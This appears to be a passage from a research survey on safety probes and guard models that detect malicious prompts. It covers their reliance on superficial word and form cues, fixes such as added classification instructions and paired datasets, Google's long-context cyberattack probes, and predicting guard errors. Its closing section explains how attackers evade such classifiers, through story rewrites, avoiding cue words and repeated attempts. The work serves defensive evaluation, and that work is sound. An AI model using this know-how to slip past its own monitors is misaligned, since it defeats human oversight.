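Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) came much closer to such a test in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, each time using one dataset of malicious prompts and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on prompts from the same two datasets.

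The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the malicious prompts with harmless ones of a similar kind, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for the cleaned prompts was now "harmless". These are the results for Gemma 3 4B when the ordinary instructions came from Dolly, a public collection:

| Source of the malicious prompts | Accuracy on original data | Accuracy on cleaned prompts | Loss, in points |
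|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 100.0% | 37.0% | 63.0 |
| AdvBench | 100.0% | 27.5% | 72.5 |
| HarmBench | 99.3% | 25.5% | 73.8 |
| JailbreakBench | 99.3% | 18.0% | 81.3 |

Across all the models and datasets, the losses ranged from 63 to 91 points. The AdvBench probe caught all the harmful prompts in its test but also flagged 72.5% of the cleaned ones. On an equal mixture of the two, its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 1.00 − 0.725) / 2, or about 64%.

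Next, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to remove the typical form of a malicious instruction. For the AdvBench prompts, accuracy rose from 24% to 83% with Gemma and from 21% to 96% with Llama. Both versions were harmless, so the form of the prompts must have caused most of the false alarms. The study doesn't report how the probes classified harmful prompts in the new form. A probe that responds to form alone should miss these, so finding such misses would have completed the case that the probes relied on form.

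The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. A prompt's form and any alarming words in it both appear to affect the probes, as they do the guard models and injection defences in earlier sections.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on the original data, with most scores above 95%. The test was therefore easy to pass without understanding harm. This doesn't prove that the probes passed it in the same way, and the cleaned prompts are much better evidence that they did.

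The models probably contained the information the probes needed. When Wang and colleagues asked the three models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. However, those prompts came from the original datasets, so we don't know how well the models would have judged the cleaned prompts.

### Better transfer without finding the cue

If the model can judge harm when asked, asking it might make its activations more useful to a probe. David and Fomin tested this in October 2026. They added a short instruction after the user's message, recorded the model's activations at the end, and then discarded the instruction so that it couldn't affect the reply.

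They compared seven instructions on three models, using LODO with 13 datasets. One instruction was to begin the answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another was the same except that the classes were "A" and "B", with no explanation of the letters. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points, compared with no added instruction, for the nine datasets that contain malicious prompts.

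| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

For Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify produces the gain, whatever the classes are. The length instruction doesn't fit this conclusion, because it was also a request to classify but made Llama's results worse. The real labels did better when the probe could flag only 1% of harmless prompts, which is closer to how companies use such probes.

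The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. With Llama, AUC on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91 points. The Qwen probe had little room to improve because its AUC was already close to the maximum on most datasets.

The method takes little effort and does not identify a wrong cue, so its four-point gain is good evidence that developers can improve transfer without a diagnosis. However, that gain would close only about half of the gap that Fomin found for Llama, if the two studies' figures were comparable. David and Fomin avoid claiming that their probe detects harmfulness itself. An instruction that refers only to "A" and "B" makes the activations easier to separate, but the probe could still be separating them by an unintended feature.

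Better data is another way to avoid diagnosis. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label, so a probe can score almost perfectly after only 32 examples. They built six datasets of up to a million examples from pairs that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes" at home, and the harmless one is about "stage money". A probe can't distinguish the two by topic or sentence form.

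These pairs were hard at first but not impossible. For the task of telling true statements from false ones, the error (1 − AUC) of probes trained on a million examples followed

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model's size cut the error by about 14%, from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. Similar laws held for the other five tasks, including harmful requests and jailbreaks. A developer can therefore expect probes trained on such pairs to improve as models grow. But Wu and Wei tested on pairs made in the same way as the training pairs, so their results don't show how the probes would do on ordinary traffic.

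While generating the harmful requests, Wu and Wei also tracked words that kept appearing on only one side of the pairs and put them on the other side in later pairs. Without that check, a word such as "never" could have become a new shortcut.

### The case for retraining instead

Finding the cause of an error takes skilled work, and a developer might reasonably prefer to spend the time on retraining. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides some of the best support for this view. The researchers took three models whose safety training others had removed and taught them to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. The standard method presents the examples in random order, but Kumar and colleagues sorted them from easy to hard, counting an example as easy if the model's own response already resembled the safe one.

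The new order reduced harmful responses on three unfamiliar benchmarks by an average of 13.6 percentage points compared with the standard method, and false refusals on XSTest stayed near zero. Both methods used the same examples and nearly the same number of training steps. Kumar and colleagues didn't need to know which cues the standard models had learned, and they ran everything on one graphics processor.

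However, retraining can make a model worse on other inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes models that answer questions about images. The more kinds of misleading cue the training data covered, the better the models did on kinds they had never seen, but the worse they did on ordinary images. A developer who tested only the difficult cases would have missed this decline. Fomin's reweighted probes show that retraining can also fail.

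Retraining and diagnosis aren't full substitutes for each other. A developer who retrains a model still has to check whether it worked, and the original test can't show this if a model using the old shortcut also passes. Testing a few hundred paired prompts takes fewer resources than most training runs. Diagnosis that takes more work, such as searching a model's activations for the responsible features, is harder to justify when a better training set is available.

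### Long inputs in Google's probes

In Google's work on Gemini, understanding the fault saved a great deal of computing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The error rates below come from test sets that the researchers assembled, not from live traffic.

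Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, then tested on attacks hidden among whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all tokens equally | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Gives more weight to important tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
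| Same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Uses the highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Uses the highest-scoring single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

Averaging explains the failure in the first row. Twenty suspicious tokens make up 20% of the average in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only about 0.002% in a prompt of 900,000. The second probe weights the tokens, but enough harmless ones can still outweigh the suspicious ones.

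The second probe fails badly under the definition by edits, because adding irrelevant code stops it from firing. But the cause need not be a misleading cue in the training data. A probe that responded only to signs of an attack would fail in the same way if it averaged them over the whole prompt. A tester who saw the 87.9% figure and looked for a shortcut could have wasted a lot of time.

Training on long prompts fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The ten-token window worked nearly as well without any long training prompts. Kramár and colleagues could design this window because they knew what was going wrong. Overcorrecting is also a risk. The probe in the last row, which relied on single tokens, missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless prompts, since almost any repository contains a few suspicious-looking words.

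### Whether test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

In the image models that Miller and colleagues studied, a better score on familiar data usually meant a better score on unfamiliar data. If safeguards behaved the same way, a company could choose the one with the best test score and worry less about why it fires.

The pattern can fail or even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on new data. Shortcut features can have the same effect. In a simple example using the cost formula, a guard that relies on the word "kill" could score 95% in a test and beat a guard that judges harm correctly 92% of the time. In the chatbot, the first would drop to 55% while the second might stay near 92%.

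Fomin's four malicious-prompt guards all score between 0.996 and 0.999 in cross-validation, but between 0.829 and 0.920 under LODO. Llama has the lowest cross-validation score of the four and the second highest LODO score. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but cross-validation can barely distinguish between guards when they all score above 0.99.

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without any labels, for example from how confident the model is. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods fail when subgroups of the data carry a strong misleading correlation. This is also when a company most needs them. On subgroups without a misleading correlation, the predicted and actual rankings agreed fairly well, with average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

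In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to predict a guard's errors one decision at a time, for companies that can't let staff read their users' messages. A separate model receives a message and the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. The researchers trained or prompted this predictor on 12 labelled datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, rotating through all 13.

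The guards did poorly on these datasets. Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time, Qwen3Guard 68% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard 69%, and each missed about half or more of the harmful inputs. The best predictors used GPT-5.4 with ten examples. They correctly judged whether the guard was right in 84%, 79% and 83% of cases, respectively, whereas always trusting the guard would be correct only as often as the guard was.

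With only two labels, predicting that a guard is wrong is the same as choosing the other label. These gains may therefore mean only that GPT-5.4 recognises harm better than the three small guards, not that it has learned their particular faults. The cheaper predictors helped much less with the stronger guards. One that used text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) improved on Granite by 14 points but on GPT-OSS-Safeguard by only one.

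Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the predictions to rank decisions. If a company accepted errors in 10% of the decisions it kept, the best predictor that gave a numerical score would let it keep 24% to 36% of the guard's decisions, depending on the guard, and send the rest for a second check. The predictions are poor for estimating a guard's overall accuracy. Even the best-calibrated predictor's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 points on average, so a company that averaged the scores could badly misjudge its guard's accuracy.

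### Natural shift and deliberate evasion

All of these estimates assume that the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the guard, such as a new product attracting programmers or users starting to paste in long documents. When an attacker changes the inputs because of the guard, the cost formula gives a different result.

Suppose the word "kill" still appears in 5% of harmless requests, but every attacker now avoids it. Then p is zero and balanced accuracy is (1 + 0 − 0.05) / 2 = 47.5%. If only half of the attackers avoid it, p is 47.5% and balanced accuracy is about 71%. A cue that has been stable for years can fail within days of someone publishing a way around it. The exception is a cue that the attacker can't remove without abandoning the attack, such as the digits of a stolen card number.

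Fomin warns that a small LODO gap does not show whether the classifier can stop an attacker who designs new prompts to get past it. In Google's results, the probe that used ten-token windows missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with a fixed list of known tricks, but 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

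A safeguard that responds to harm instead of a shortcut is harder to evade, but an attacker can still evade it by hiding the harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each prompt as a language model without a probe, still missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 2.4% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.976⁵⁰, or about 70%. A company can use the average error rate on expected traffic to estimate failures from natural shift, but to estimate failures from evasion it needs to give testers a realistic number of attempts, let them see what a real attacker would see, and count how many testers eventually get through.
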